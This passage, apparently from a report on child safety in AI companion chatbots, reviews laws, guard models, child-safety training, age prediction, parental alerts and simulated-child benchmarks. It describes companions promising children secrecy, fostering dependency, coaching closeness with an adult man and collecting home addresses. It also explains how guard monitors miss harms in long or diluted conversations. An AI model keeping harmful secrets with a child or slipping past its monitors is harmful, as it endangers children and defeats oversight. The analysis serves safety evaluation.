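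The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would introduce independent audits nationwide. The U.S. Senate's *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026), better known as the GUARD Act, passed committee in May and focuses on age checks and disclosures.

### Objections and replies

The KIDS Act is vague on its most important point. Roeingh accepts its aim but argues that nobody can say clearly when attachment becomes dependency, and that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The Future of Life Institute supports the proposal, but its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) also calls for clearly defined duties and independent verification. California's list of 14 behaviours is easier to test but misses some cases, such as Maya's bowl. A workable law probably needs both a broad duty to catch new problems and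 a list of behaviours that companies must measure.

Rules like these face a serious free-expression objection in the US, where the Ninth Circuit has already blocked one Californian duty to assess risks to children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has raised concerns about expression, privacy and unclear definitions in a federal chatbot bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. California can reply that SB 1119 makes a company test its own product for fairly specific injuries, whereas the earlier law made companies give opinions on the risks of content. That difference is real but may not be enough, since several of the 14 rules plainly govern what a chatbot may say.

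Age checks can mean collecting identity documents from everyone, including adults. To limit this intrusion, New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on a government ID alone, and to delete the data afterwards. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user a child's protections. That is easy for Bracken, which is only for children, but a general companion app would have to choose between checking its adult users and treating them as children.

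The last objection is that children will lose something useful. Stanciuc reports that a technology industry group warned New York's law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF prefers parental controls to bans because families differ. California's rules on time and memory largely take that approach, since parents can change the defaults.

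Safe defaults protect a child whose parents have never opened the settings, but parental control works only if parents know what is going on, and many don't. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a French survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general AI tools at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used AI, 14% confided in it.

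The laws could also make companions less kind to children. A company that faces a penalty of up to $15,000 per child for intentionally breaking SB 1119 has good reason to steer Bracken the fox away from feelings altogether. SB 1119 does protect age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But when Maya tells Bracken that nobody sat with her at lunch, the company may still find it safest for him to politely change the subject.

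## Safeguards outside the character

A company can let Bracken the fox talk about Maya's lonely lunch and use a separate safeguard to check its replies, rather than making it avoid feelings altogether. The fourth premise of the case against relying on a character card is that nothing outside the character reliably catches its failures. Guard models, child-safety training, age checks and alerts to parents all catch some failures, but they add little if they work only in conversations where the character would have behaved well anyway.

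### Independent safeguards

Suppose a companion's character fails in 50 of every 1,000 conversations, or 5%, and a separate check would miss a failure in 200 of the 1,000, or 20%. If the two are unrelated, the check misses 10 of the 50 failures, so a bad reply reaches the child in 1% of conversations. If all 50 failures fall among the 200 conversations that defeat the check, it catches none of them and the rate stays at 5%. In symbols,

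$$P(F \cap M) = P(F)\,P(M \mid F)$$

where $F$ means that the character fails and $M$ that the check would miss the failure. $P(M \mid F)$, the check's miss rate among the character's actual failures, is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Engineers call the use of several safeguards defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires it, because no single technique is good enough. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that multiplying the safeguards' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely.

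A check outside the character can lose most of its benefit if the two share even one weakness. In this invented example, a fifth of all chats are long pretend games, which are hard for both the character and the check.

| | Pretend games (20% of chats) | Other chats (80%) | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character fails | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| Check would miss a failure | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Bad reply reaches the child | 16.8% | 0.05% | 3.4% |

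The overall rates are still 5% and 20%, and within each kind of chat the two safeguards are independent. Even so, bad replies get through in 3.4% of conversations instead of 1%. A company therefore can't rely on a guard's miss rate from a general test. It has to run the guard on its own companion's failures.

### Checking one message or the whole conversation

Guard models are usually language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often with a category such as self-harm. When a guard labels a draft reply unsafe, the app can replace it.

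A guard is partly independent of the companion because it plays no character to drift from and doesn't build on its own earlier replies. Blocking a reply also helps later in the conversation if the app stores the replacement instead of the original, because the lapse is then not there for the companion to follow as an example.

But a guard that is itself a language model may share the companion's weaknesses. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) says that even models from different companies may fail together, because they can have training data and design choices in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which models with more errors in common were worse at overseeing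 each other. Using one model as both companion and guard to save money is therefore a poor choice.

The guard's performance also depends on how much text it receives. Bracken's promise to keep a secret looks harmless without the earlier turns, but guards get worse at finding unsafe text as the harmless text around it grows.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on unsafe passages placed in harmless text from Wikipedia. On average, the guards caught about 73% of the passages in 256-word texts and 23% in 32,768-word texts. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used guard from Meta, fell from 66% to 38% by 1,024 words and to 15% at 32,768. If Maya and Bracken together use 40 words per turn, they would pass 1,024 words at turn 26.

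Length alone reduced detection less than dilution did. When the researchers filled the text with copies of the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. The results may not carry over exactly to companions, because earlier turns, unlike unrelated Wikipedia text, can clarify what a reply means.

One remedy is to split the text into pieces and check each one. Doing this with settings adjusted for length improved the average performance of six guards by 22%. For Bracken, though, a piece containing the promise but not the bowl would again look harmless. The company could instead check each new reply together with the ten turns before it, which would include the bowl but miss a pattern that develops over weeks. Yu and colleagues suggest combining two approaches from their interviews, using one detector for single alarming events and another for patterns over time.

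### CompanionGuard

Liao and colleagues used the failures in their CompanionEval tests to train CompanionGuard, a guard for companions. For each unsafe dialogue, they located the first reply that the judge model had cited as unsafe:

$$t^* = \min \mathcal{E}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of turns with a cited reply. The dialogue through the reply before $t^*$ became a safe training example, and the dialogue through the reply at $t^*$ became an unsafe one. Everything after $t^*$ was discarded. In Maya's case, the safe example would end with Bracken asking whether she had cut herself, and the unsafe one would add her request and Bracken's promise. The two examples are meant to teach the guard where a conversation goes wrong.

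CompanionGuard is a version of Llama-Guard-3-8B fine-tuned on 16,846 examples and tested on another 857. Its macro-F1 was 68.31, 30.95 points above gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a general guard model from OpenAI given the same safety policy. Most of that gain seems to come simply from training on companion dialogues, because training on whole dialogues still gave 67.33.

Macro-F1 is built from two rates. For one category of harm, precision is the share of the guard's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. F1 is high only if both are high:

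$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 13 harm categories and the safe category. A guard loses points if it blocks an unsafe reply but names the wrong harm, so a macro-F1 of 68.31 doesn't mean it catches 68% of unsafe replies.

The number of unsafe examples the classifier catches can be calculated from its published accuracy and F1 on the simpler task of labeling examples safe or unsafe. The last two columns of this table come from that calculation, based on the 528 unsafe and 329 safe test examples.

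| Model acting as guard | Macro-F1 | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 68.31 | 74% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.87 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.43 | 71% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 37.36 | 46% | 19% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 20.20 | 16% | 3% |

CompanionGuard missed 138 of the 528 unsafe examples, or 26%. GPT-5.6 Luna missed far fewer, and its F1 score for separating safe from unsafe examples was slightly higher (78.61 vs. 77.46). But it flagged nearly everything, so a companion using it as a guard could hardly hold a conversation.

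CompanionGuard's performance also varied by type of harm. Its F1 was 84.78 for substance abuse but only 46.15 for manipulation and 24.00 for disregard, which covers cold or dismissive treatment of the user. Manipulation and disregard are relational harms, which general guards handle worst.

CompanionGuard did much worse on real conversations. On CompanionHarm, a set of 1,391 real companion dialogues, its macro-F1 was 19.11 and its accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 69.8% for labelling every dialogue safe. On a second set, of Replika conversations, its macro-F1 was 41.52. Both scores were better than those of Llama-Guard-3-8B with the same policy, so the training transferred somewhat, but not well enough for CompanionGuard to be the main protection in a children's product. Its training data came from simulated users of all ages, and none of its 13 categories covers encouraging a child to keep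 secrets.

### Training child safety into the model

A company can also make bad replies rarer by training the companion's model for children. Arif and colleagues did this with KIDLlama, a version of Llama-3.1-8B for children aged 7 to 11.

Six stronger models wrote answers to children's questions, then revised them over two rounds using criticism from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge in KIDBench. The team kept only answers that scored 5 out of 5 on every measure, which left 22,097 training examples. They first trained KIDLlama to imitate these answers, then had it write its own and rewarded it for higher scores. The scores and criticism came from KIDGuardLlama, a smaller judge that had learned to imitate DeepSeek's judgements and gave exactly the same score about 80% of the time.

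In five-turn conversations, KIDLlama's replies declined much more slowly than those of the model it started from.

| Model | Points lost per turn, age not given | Points lost per turn, age given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| KIDLlama | 0.030 | 0.022 |

Telling the original model the child's age had not slowed its decline, so training appears to have helped where an instruction didn't. Nearly all the improvement came from the first stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate good answers. Some versions from that stage were slightly steadier than the final model.

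The main weakness of this result is that the evaluation wasn't independent of the training. DeepSeek helped choose the training answers, shaped the rewards through KIDGuardLlama, and scored the finished model. If DeepSeek overlooks a kind of bad reply, the training won't remove it and the test won't reveal it. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and also collected human judgements.

Three people compared answers from KIDLlama and Qwen-3.6-27B, a larger model that had done best in the automatic tests. They preferred KIDLlama's in 53, 56 and 53 of 90 cases, and Qwen's in 27, 34 and 37. A child psychologist and a second reviewer trained in psychology also preferred KIDLlama in blind comparisons, though they wanted clearer advice and less excessive validation. This is good evidence that KIDLlama answers single questions better. None of the reviewers judged whether its answers stay better through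 a conversation, so the evidence for its stability still comes from DeepSeek's scores.

KIDLlama also did well in a small check of advice about trusted adults, a problem that matters for Bracken. All 16 of its replies named a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse, while none of the original model's did.

These tests did not assign KIDLlama a fox character. Lu and colleagues found that a few sentences describing a harmful character could undo most trained refusals, so a company would have to check that a playful character card didn't weaken KIDLlama's trained behavior. Activation capping and a safe example at the end of the context could help maintain that behavior, but neither would teach the model a new rule about secrets.

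### Predicting a user's age

A general chatbot has to identify children before it can apply protections meant for them. ChatGPT is the chatbot American children mention most often. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses signals such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the account's age. An adult misclassified as a minor can verify their age by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days.

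OpenAI calls its age prediction "not perfect" but gives no error rate. Outside tests suggest it can be slow at best. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, where Fowler works. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 messages that included references to puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to its teen version, even though one of its replies referred to the user's age.

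This doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, whose accounts may have months of history. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system also put some adults in teen mode, and that they worried about the privacy risks of proving their age.

If age prediction fails to identify a child as a minor, the child loses several protections at once, however well each one works, because the teen version's content filters and other safeguards depend on the account's age category. Parents can't easily correct the mistake because, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can verify the account's age. A teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so.

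Bracken's app avoids this problem if it treats every user as a child, but Character.AI depends on its age check to keep under-18s out of its chats.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It combines settings, prompts, filters and interface features for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive a notification in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

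The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August, and again after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Some of those conversations lasted an hour. The testers received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

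The Institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI later gave another explanation, that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well after that. The tests don't give an overall miss rate, but a parent who links an account during a crisis can't count on an alert that evening.

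ChatGPT's own replies in a crisis changed too. In replies to messages that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%, but ChatGPT suggested a trusted adult more often. It still refused explicit sexual role-play. The launch may not have caused all these changes, since OpenAI could have altered the model at the same time.

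The Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s. The Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including some companies whose products it tests, but says it has full editorial control.

### False alarms and human review

A person could review each flag before anyone contacts a parent. If one in 100 of Bracken's replies is unsafe, 10,000 replies would produce about 74 correct flags and 2,680 false ones at CompanionGuard's test rates. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need 46 hours.

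The real number of false flags should be lower, because every safe example in the test came from just before a failure and was probably harder to classify than ordinary talk. But even a guard that wrongly flagged only 1% of safe replies would produce 99 false flags alongside those 74 correct ones. Reviewers can discard false flags, but they have to read a child's private conversations to do it, and they can't catch the 26 unsafe replies the guard missed.

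A false alarm does little harm if the app only replaces a reply. Bracken could say that den rules don't cover broken bowls, and Maya might not notice that anything had happened. Telling her mother is much more serious, so a company should set a lower threshold for replacing replies than for sending alerts. Most of the child development specialists whom Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters.

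The specialists worried that young people would stop confiding in a companion that reported to their parents. A more sensitive alert system can therefore reach fewer families. Suppose 100 children in danger tell their companion, and alerts reach the parents of 50. If a more sensitive system catches 80% of disclosures but 40 of the children stop confiding, it reaches only 48 families and sends more false alarms.

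These interviews concerned users aged 13 to 21, and a nine-year-old may expect less privacy. But the problem is worse for a child whose parent is the danger, because she may say nothing if she knows about the alerts. Both groups wanted alerts to explain the situation and offer guidance instead of sending a raw transcript. Specialists also suggested connecting young people directly with a human professional, which would let some of them get help without going through a parent.

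### When the character fails

Several safeguards keep working if Bracken abandons its card, but each has gaps of its own.

| Safeguard | Does it work without the character? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Yes | Long conversations, and harms outside its policy |
| Child-safety training | Partly, since a role can weaken trained habits | Rules that the training didn't cover |
| Age check | Yes | It doesn't check replies |
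| Session limits and memory switched off | Yes | Failures in the first few minutes |
| Alerts from a separate detector | Yes | Missed signs, and children who stop confiding |
| The fox's own advice to tell a grown-up | No, unless training also supports it | Any loss of the character |

The fourth premise is therefore too strong for dangers that general training and filters already cover, such as explicit sexual content, although those protections still miss cases. It is most plausible for rules that appear only on the character card. If the only instruction about secrets is on the fox's card, no other part of the product will catch the fox promising to keep one.

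Bracken's company could add the rule against promising secrecy to a guard's policy and give the guard the last ten turns with each draft reply. Suppose the fox promises secrecy in ten of 500 long conversations, or 2%, and the guard misses 26% of such promises in general tests. If these failures are independent, a promise would reach the child in about 0.5% of these conversations. If the den story that leads the fox to promise secrecy also gets past the guard, the figure could be as high as 2%.

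## What tests with simulated children can show

To find out how often its fox, Bracken, promises secrecy, a company would probably have one language model play Maya, run her conversation many times, and have another model mark Bracken's replies. It is unlikely to test the fox on hundreds of real nine-year-olds. Most of the evidence about how models treat children over several turns comes from simulated tests like this.

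Researchers use simulated children mainly for ethical reasons. A useful test looks for conversations in which a companion fails, and nobody should deliberately put a real child into those. Simulations are also inexpensive, and researchers can run them for as long as they need and test dozens of models with the same problem.

A score is evidence about a real child's safety only if the scenario resembles something that happens to children, the simulated child behaves as a child would, the judge recognises a bad reply, and the product tested is the one that children use. Torney, in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, raises much the same issues and calls them unresolved for everyone in the field, including Common Sense Media. Strength on one condition doesn't make up for weakness on another, so an excellent judge is little help if the simulated child behaves like an adult.

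### Six benchmarks and how they treat refusals

In KORA, an open-source benchmark, a model plays a child for three turns. ChildSafe, introduced in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), runs for five. The other benchmarks here use single prompts. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 500, and *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) has 200, many adapted from tests of adult misuse. *SproutBench* (2025) covers children's cognitive, emotional and social development. According to Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, MinorBench grew out of a chatbot in a middle school.

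| Benchmark | Ages | Turns | Risks covered | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KORA | 7–9, 10–12, 13–17 | Usually 3 | 26, including attachment to AI and cheating at school | Grades each conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary |
| CAREBench | Minors, not split by age | 1 | 12, of which eight concern people using AI to harm children | A bare refusal passes |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 7–12, 13–17 | 1 | 13 categories, including self-harm and privacy | Ranks refusals, with an explained refusal best |
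| MinorBench | School-age children | 1 | Content unsuitable for minors | Refusal counts as success |
| SproutBench | Early childhood to adolescence | 1 | Includes emotional dependency and privacy | Looks for support as well as safety |
| ChildSafe | 6–8, 9–11, 12–14, 15–17 | 5 | Nine dimensions, including emotional safety | Scores each dimension from 0 to 1 |

Most tests with simulated children include few below school age. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* helps fill that gap with 2,312 prompts in 23 languages.

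The last column of the table matters a great deal for a companion. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues answered every CAREBench prompt with the same one-line refusal, the refusal passed 99.9% of the time. They deliberately left excessive refusal to other tests, so a fox character that turned away every lonely child could get a nearly perfect score if a company used CAREBench alone.

Refusals are hard to rank. On the scale that Jiao and colleagues use, a flat "I can't help with that" scores better than an evasive reply. Yet many parents would prefer the evasive reply in their example, which answers a question about skipping school by gently asking whether something is wrong. ChildSafe has a different problem, because it gives zero to any reply that contains a phrase banned for the child's age. "Meet up" is one of the phrases it treats as high-risk for the youngest group, so a warning never to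 meet up with a stranger would fail as the method is written.

### Whether the scenarios resemble children's lives

Arif and colleagues based KIDBench's scenarios on X and Reddit posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described things children had asked. The scenarios therefore draw on real events, but they favour questions that an adult heard and thought worth posting. Nobody would have posted about Maya's request to hide the bowl, because no adult was there.

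Safe-Child-LLM includes 38 prompts in which younger children ask for help with something illegal, but none in which they treat the chatbot as human. The teenage set has 15 prompts in that category. The omission is odd because younger children are probably the most likely to believe that a chatbot presented as a talking fox is alive.

Expert review can remove implausible scenarios. A clinical psychologist who reviewed CAREBench prompts rated 73% of them very realistic and 88% very plausible, and the team revised the ones that fell short. But a plausible scenario may still be rare, so a model's failure rate on a list of scenarios is not the rate at which it would fail with real children. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which describes a test of ten models with simulated teenagers and adults, makes this point about its own scores.

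CAREBench's results show how much an overall score depends on the mix of scenarios. Over three runs, Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable replies to 2.3% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 to 58.0%. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than most, and GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4.

These totals are a poor guide to companions, because most of the risks they cover involve someone using AI against a child, for example to impersonate a trusted adult. Claude Fable 5 almost never failed on several of those. When the child was the user, it failed on 26% of prompts about replacing a therapist, 17% of those about emotional dependency, 7% of those about treating AI as a person, and 7% of those about major mental illness. These four categories must contain relatively few prompts, because if all 12 categories were the same size, these four alone would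 give it an overall failure rate of 4.8%, twice the actual figure.

GPT-5.5 failed on 56% of prompts about treating AI as a person, 47% of those about online grooming, 44% about emotional dependency and 39% about major mental illness. All seven models failed on three prompts. One came from a user grieving over a model update, one discouraged outside help, and one presented a grooming request as a question about teenage slang. Companion makers should therefore look at the relational categories first and give little weight to the overall score.

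### Whether the simulated child behaves like a child

Three annotators checked 100 messages from KIDBench's simulated child and rated 70% as clearly child-like for ages 7 to 11, 26% as having minor issues and 4% as not child-like. That is fairly good for single messages, but if those rates applied independently to each message, only 17% of the five-question dialogues would be clearly child-like throughout, and 18% would contain at least one message that wasn't child-like.

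Murali and colleagues compared their simulated children's language with CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of children's speech, on sentence length, variety of vocabulary and complexity of grammar. They found no significant differences, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.21. This is weak evidence that the simulated language is realistic, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference and children talk to their families differently from how they type to a fox character.

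Models can also imitate a child's speech much more easily than a child's behaviour. In ChildSafe's published samples, the simulated child sometimes takes the assistant's role. When asked for help with fractions, the simulated 15-to-17-year-old offers to look up the answer. A real nine-year-old also gets bored, misunderstands replies or leaves to eat, and checking a model's vocabulary cannot show whether it does these things at the right moments. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) notes that no existing method measures whether an agent reasons like a particular age group.

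Simulated adults have been checked more thoroughly. For their Replika study, Juneja and Lomidze had a clinical psychologist review the characters, then had each simulated user fill in a standard questionnaire, such as one for depression. All scored in the severe or clinical range. A second model scored each message for consistency with the character, and a score that was too low triggered a rewrite. These steps keep a character consistent, but the questionnaire is partly circular, because a model told that it is depressed will describe the symptoms.

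Safety training also makes these tests harder to run, since many models refuse to play a child in a sensitive scene. Arif and colleagues suppressed refusals in their actor model by altering its activations, and found no refusals in 500 messages. Liao and colleagues excluded dialogues that a safety filter on their simulated user had cut short. If the filter stopped the most dangerous conversations most often, CompanionEval's failure rates leave out some of the cases that matter most.

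Researchers also choose how much pressure the simulated child applies. Liao and colleagues compared several models as the simulated user and adopted the one that had produced the highest failure rate. The MIT Media Lab team instead had experts compare six candidates without knowing which was which. Experts then rated 81.4% of a sample of the resulting conversations as realistic, though they also thought 70.9% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Testing under heavy pressure is useful for finding faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary child would meet them.

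Murali and colleagues claim only that their simulated children are plausible, and they don't treat a pass as a guarantee of safety. Most of these tests should be read the same way. If Bracken promises secrecy to a simulated Maya, the promise is real output, and any parent can read the transcript and judge whether a child might have typed Maya's messages. Consistent refusals from Bracken are reassuring only to the extent that the simulated children tried what real children would.

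### Whether the judge is right

Researchers usually check a judge model by comparing its labels with people's. Simple percentages can mislead when most replies are safe, because two judges who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time whatever they think of the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

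Suppose two people each call ten of 100 replies unsafe, but only five are the same replies. They agree on 90 of the 100, even though each judged safe half of the replies the other called unsafe. By chance they would agree on 82% ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$), so kappa is $0.08 / 0.18$, or 0.44.

CompanionEval's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed almost perfectly with human labels (a kappa of 0.95), which shows that it can apply a written definition of a harm much as people do. This agreement is not evidence that the definitions cover what harms a child, and they leave out secrets kept from parents.

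Agreement is lower on whether a reply is acceptable for a child. CAREBench combines scores from three models, and its verdicts matched parents' at a kappa of 0.55. In a check on 30 prompts, two parents judging the same replies agreed at 0.52. The automatic judge matched a parent about as well as another parent did, but parents often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight in the combined score, and a 2 out of 5 from it fails a reply even if the other two models give the safest score. This could favour Claude models, though GPT-5.4 was also a judge and finished last.

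Expert ratings don't settle the matter either, because experts disagree with each other. In a review of 18 measures for MIT Media Lab, a majority of the outside experts agreed with the judge model in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667). On a similar scale, the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, depending on the measure. A low figure may mean that the measure is badly defined, which a better judge model wouldn't fix.

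KIDBench has the least direct check on its judge. Arif and colleagues compared seven models as judges on 100 replies and chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its consistency, valid output and cost. It was the strictest of the seven, and nobody calibrated its scores against expert scores. A strict judge can still rank models correctly if it is equally strict with all of them, but a KIDBench score of 4 doesn't correspond to a known level of safety for a child.

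A judge model may also grade its own responses. GPT-5.2 is the standard judge for KORA's conversations, and it scored higher in KORA than the newer GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. The newer models may be worse with children, but GPT-5.2 may also favor its own responses. A second judge from another company would make the comparison more reliable.

### Models and the apps built on them

*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* (Herlin, spring 2026) reports KORA's results for models from nine companies. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart. Models scored 27% on attachment to AI, 28% on mental health and 16% on academic dishonesty.

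Every model improved when told the child's age, by 26 points on average according to Herlin. The five areas listed in the article all improved, but by between 8 and 27 points, which would normally give a lower average. Because added information can change the results this much, a test of a model on its own may not describe a product built on it. A company can add the child's age, a character card, a memory and a guard model, and each can improve or worsen the result.

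KORA has since tested 11 popular apps through their ordinary user interfaces, with simulated children aged 10 to 17. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed. No app earned an A, one earned a B, and most of the others fell in the middle of the A-to-E scale. Seven apps coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten took down a full name, home address and school routine without any warning. Eight had no real way to report abuse to an authority that could act.

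Most apps handled explicit dangers such as sexual abuse and hate speech well but did worse on grooming, manipulation and attachment. Educational apps were safer than companions and assistants. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, which is a reason to test how apps behave as well as inspect their features. Character.AI promised a lonely ten-year-old a secret friendship that would never end, much like the one Bracken's card forbids. A child would now have to get past the app's age check to have that conversation.

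KORA used each app's default mode and set up a child's profile only where sign-up required one. This matches what a child who never mentions her age would encounter, but it can leave out protections that a parent would have switched on.

The best predictor of a high safety score differed between the two rounds. Among models it was referring the child to a trusted adult ($R^2$ of 0.77), while among apps it was avoiding flattery. Both findings should be read cautiously, because the same judge grades a conversation's safety and the behaviours used to predict it. A judge that favours referrals will score conversations containing them as safer, which produces the correlation whether or not referrals protect children.

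Torney describes a slower method, in which child-safety experts talk to the real product through test accounts set to a particular age. This method covers the filters and parental controls that tests of the model alone leave out. It can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the results appear.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose Bracken's company fixes every failure it finds, runs the test again and sees none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent conversations all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

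$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean conversations, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, that would be up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering that upper limit to ten a day would take 300,000 clean conversations.

Published tests are far smaller for any single risk. KORA held four conversations per risk with each app. The $3/n$ shortcut is too rough with so few conversations, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate, so an app that passed all four conversations about grooming could still fail about half the time. The total of 1,144 conversations is large enough to show that the problem is widespread among these apps, but four are too few to show that any one app is safe on a given risk.

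The rule also requires independent conversations, and 30 versions of Maya's den are not 30 separate pieces of evidence. If the fox refuses in one, it will probably refuse in the others for the same reason. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of conversations as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs of each scenario and $\rho$ is how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table shows 3,000 clean conversations with $\rho$ set at 0.5 for illustration.

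| Different scenarios | Runs of each | Effective number | Upper bound | Failures a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | 0.55% | Up to 5,500 |
| 100 | 30 | 194 | 1.5% | Up to 15,500 |
| 10 | 300 | 20 | 15% | Up to 150,000 |

If a test produces no failures, $\rho$ can't be measured because every result is the same, so it is safer to count scenarios than conversations. Even different scenarios may overlap. Liao and colleagues built their 1,300 settings around 135 specific harmful behaviours, about ten settings per behaviour, and one model wrote all the characters and scenes.

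The bound on the failure rate holds only for conversations like the ones in the test. If the simulated children push harder than real ones, the true rate is probably lower. The 3,000 clean conversations are not evidence about den secrets if none of the simulated children ever asks for one.

### Seven turns and three months

A nine-year-old who sends 12 messages in ten minutes each day will pass 1,000 turns in three months. Suppose the company has shown that Bracken fails in at most 1 in 1,000 seven-turn conversations. Her 1,000 turns are equal in length to about 143 of these conversations, so if the failure rate stays constant, her chance of seeing at least one failure could be as high as 13%. If replies get worse as the context fills up, her risk could be higher, and a seven-turn test would not detect the increase.

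Adding turns is fairly easy. KORA has a tool that continues recorded conversations, so researchers can compare the same scenario after three turns and after eight. A company could also start a test from a long saved conversation with its memories in place, then try Maya's request at turn 200 without simulating the earlier turns again.

Attachment is much harder to test. A simulated child can say she misses the fox, but she hasn't missed it, stopped seeing her friends or lost any sleep. Even the month-long simulations by Shen and colleagues measured only how companions responded to a model's description of a child. The simulations could reveal that a companion encourages dependence, but not how many children would become dependent on it.

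### Real children and real logs

Studies of real children can supply evidence that simulations lack, as long as researchers don't try to provoke harm. ToyTalk, for example, showed how 76 children responded when a toy misunderstood them. A study of harmless play could measure how often a nine-year-old changes the subject, repeats a request or accepts a refusal. Researchers could then check whether a simulated child does the same.

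A small study with real children still needs a parent's permission, the child's agreement and a plan for what to do if the child mentions abuse. It also can't measure rare failures. If 76 children each had one conversation without a problem, the true failure rate could still be about 4%. Such a study would mainly help make simulated children more realistic, which would make the larger tests more useful.

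Companies' own logs contain far more conversations than simulated tests. Researchers could use them to learn which problems come up in real use, how late in a chat they appear and how use changes over months. Herlin asks companies to share anonymised usage data because only they can currently see it. Logs from volunteers, like the Character.AI chats that Yu and colleagues collected, are useful but come only from people willing to share them.

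Removing names wouldn't make children's logs anonymous. Maya's mother would still recognise the broken blue bowl. Children also can't be expected to foresee that strangers might read what they told a fox companion. Companies could reduce the intrusion by analysing conversations on their own systems and releasing only counts, but outsiders would have to trust those counts.

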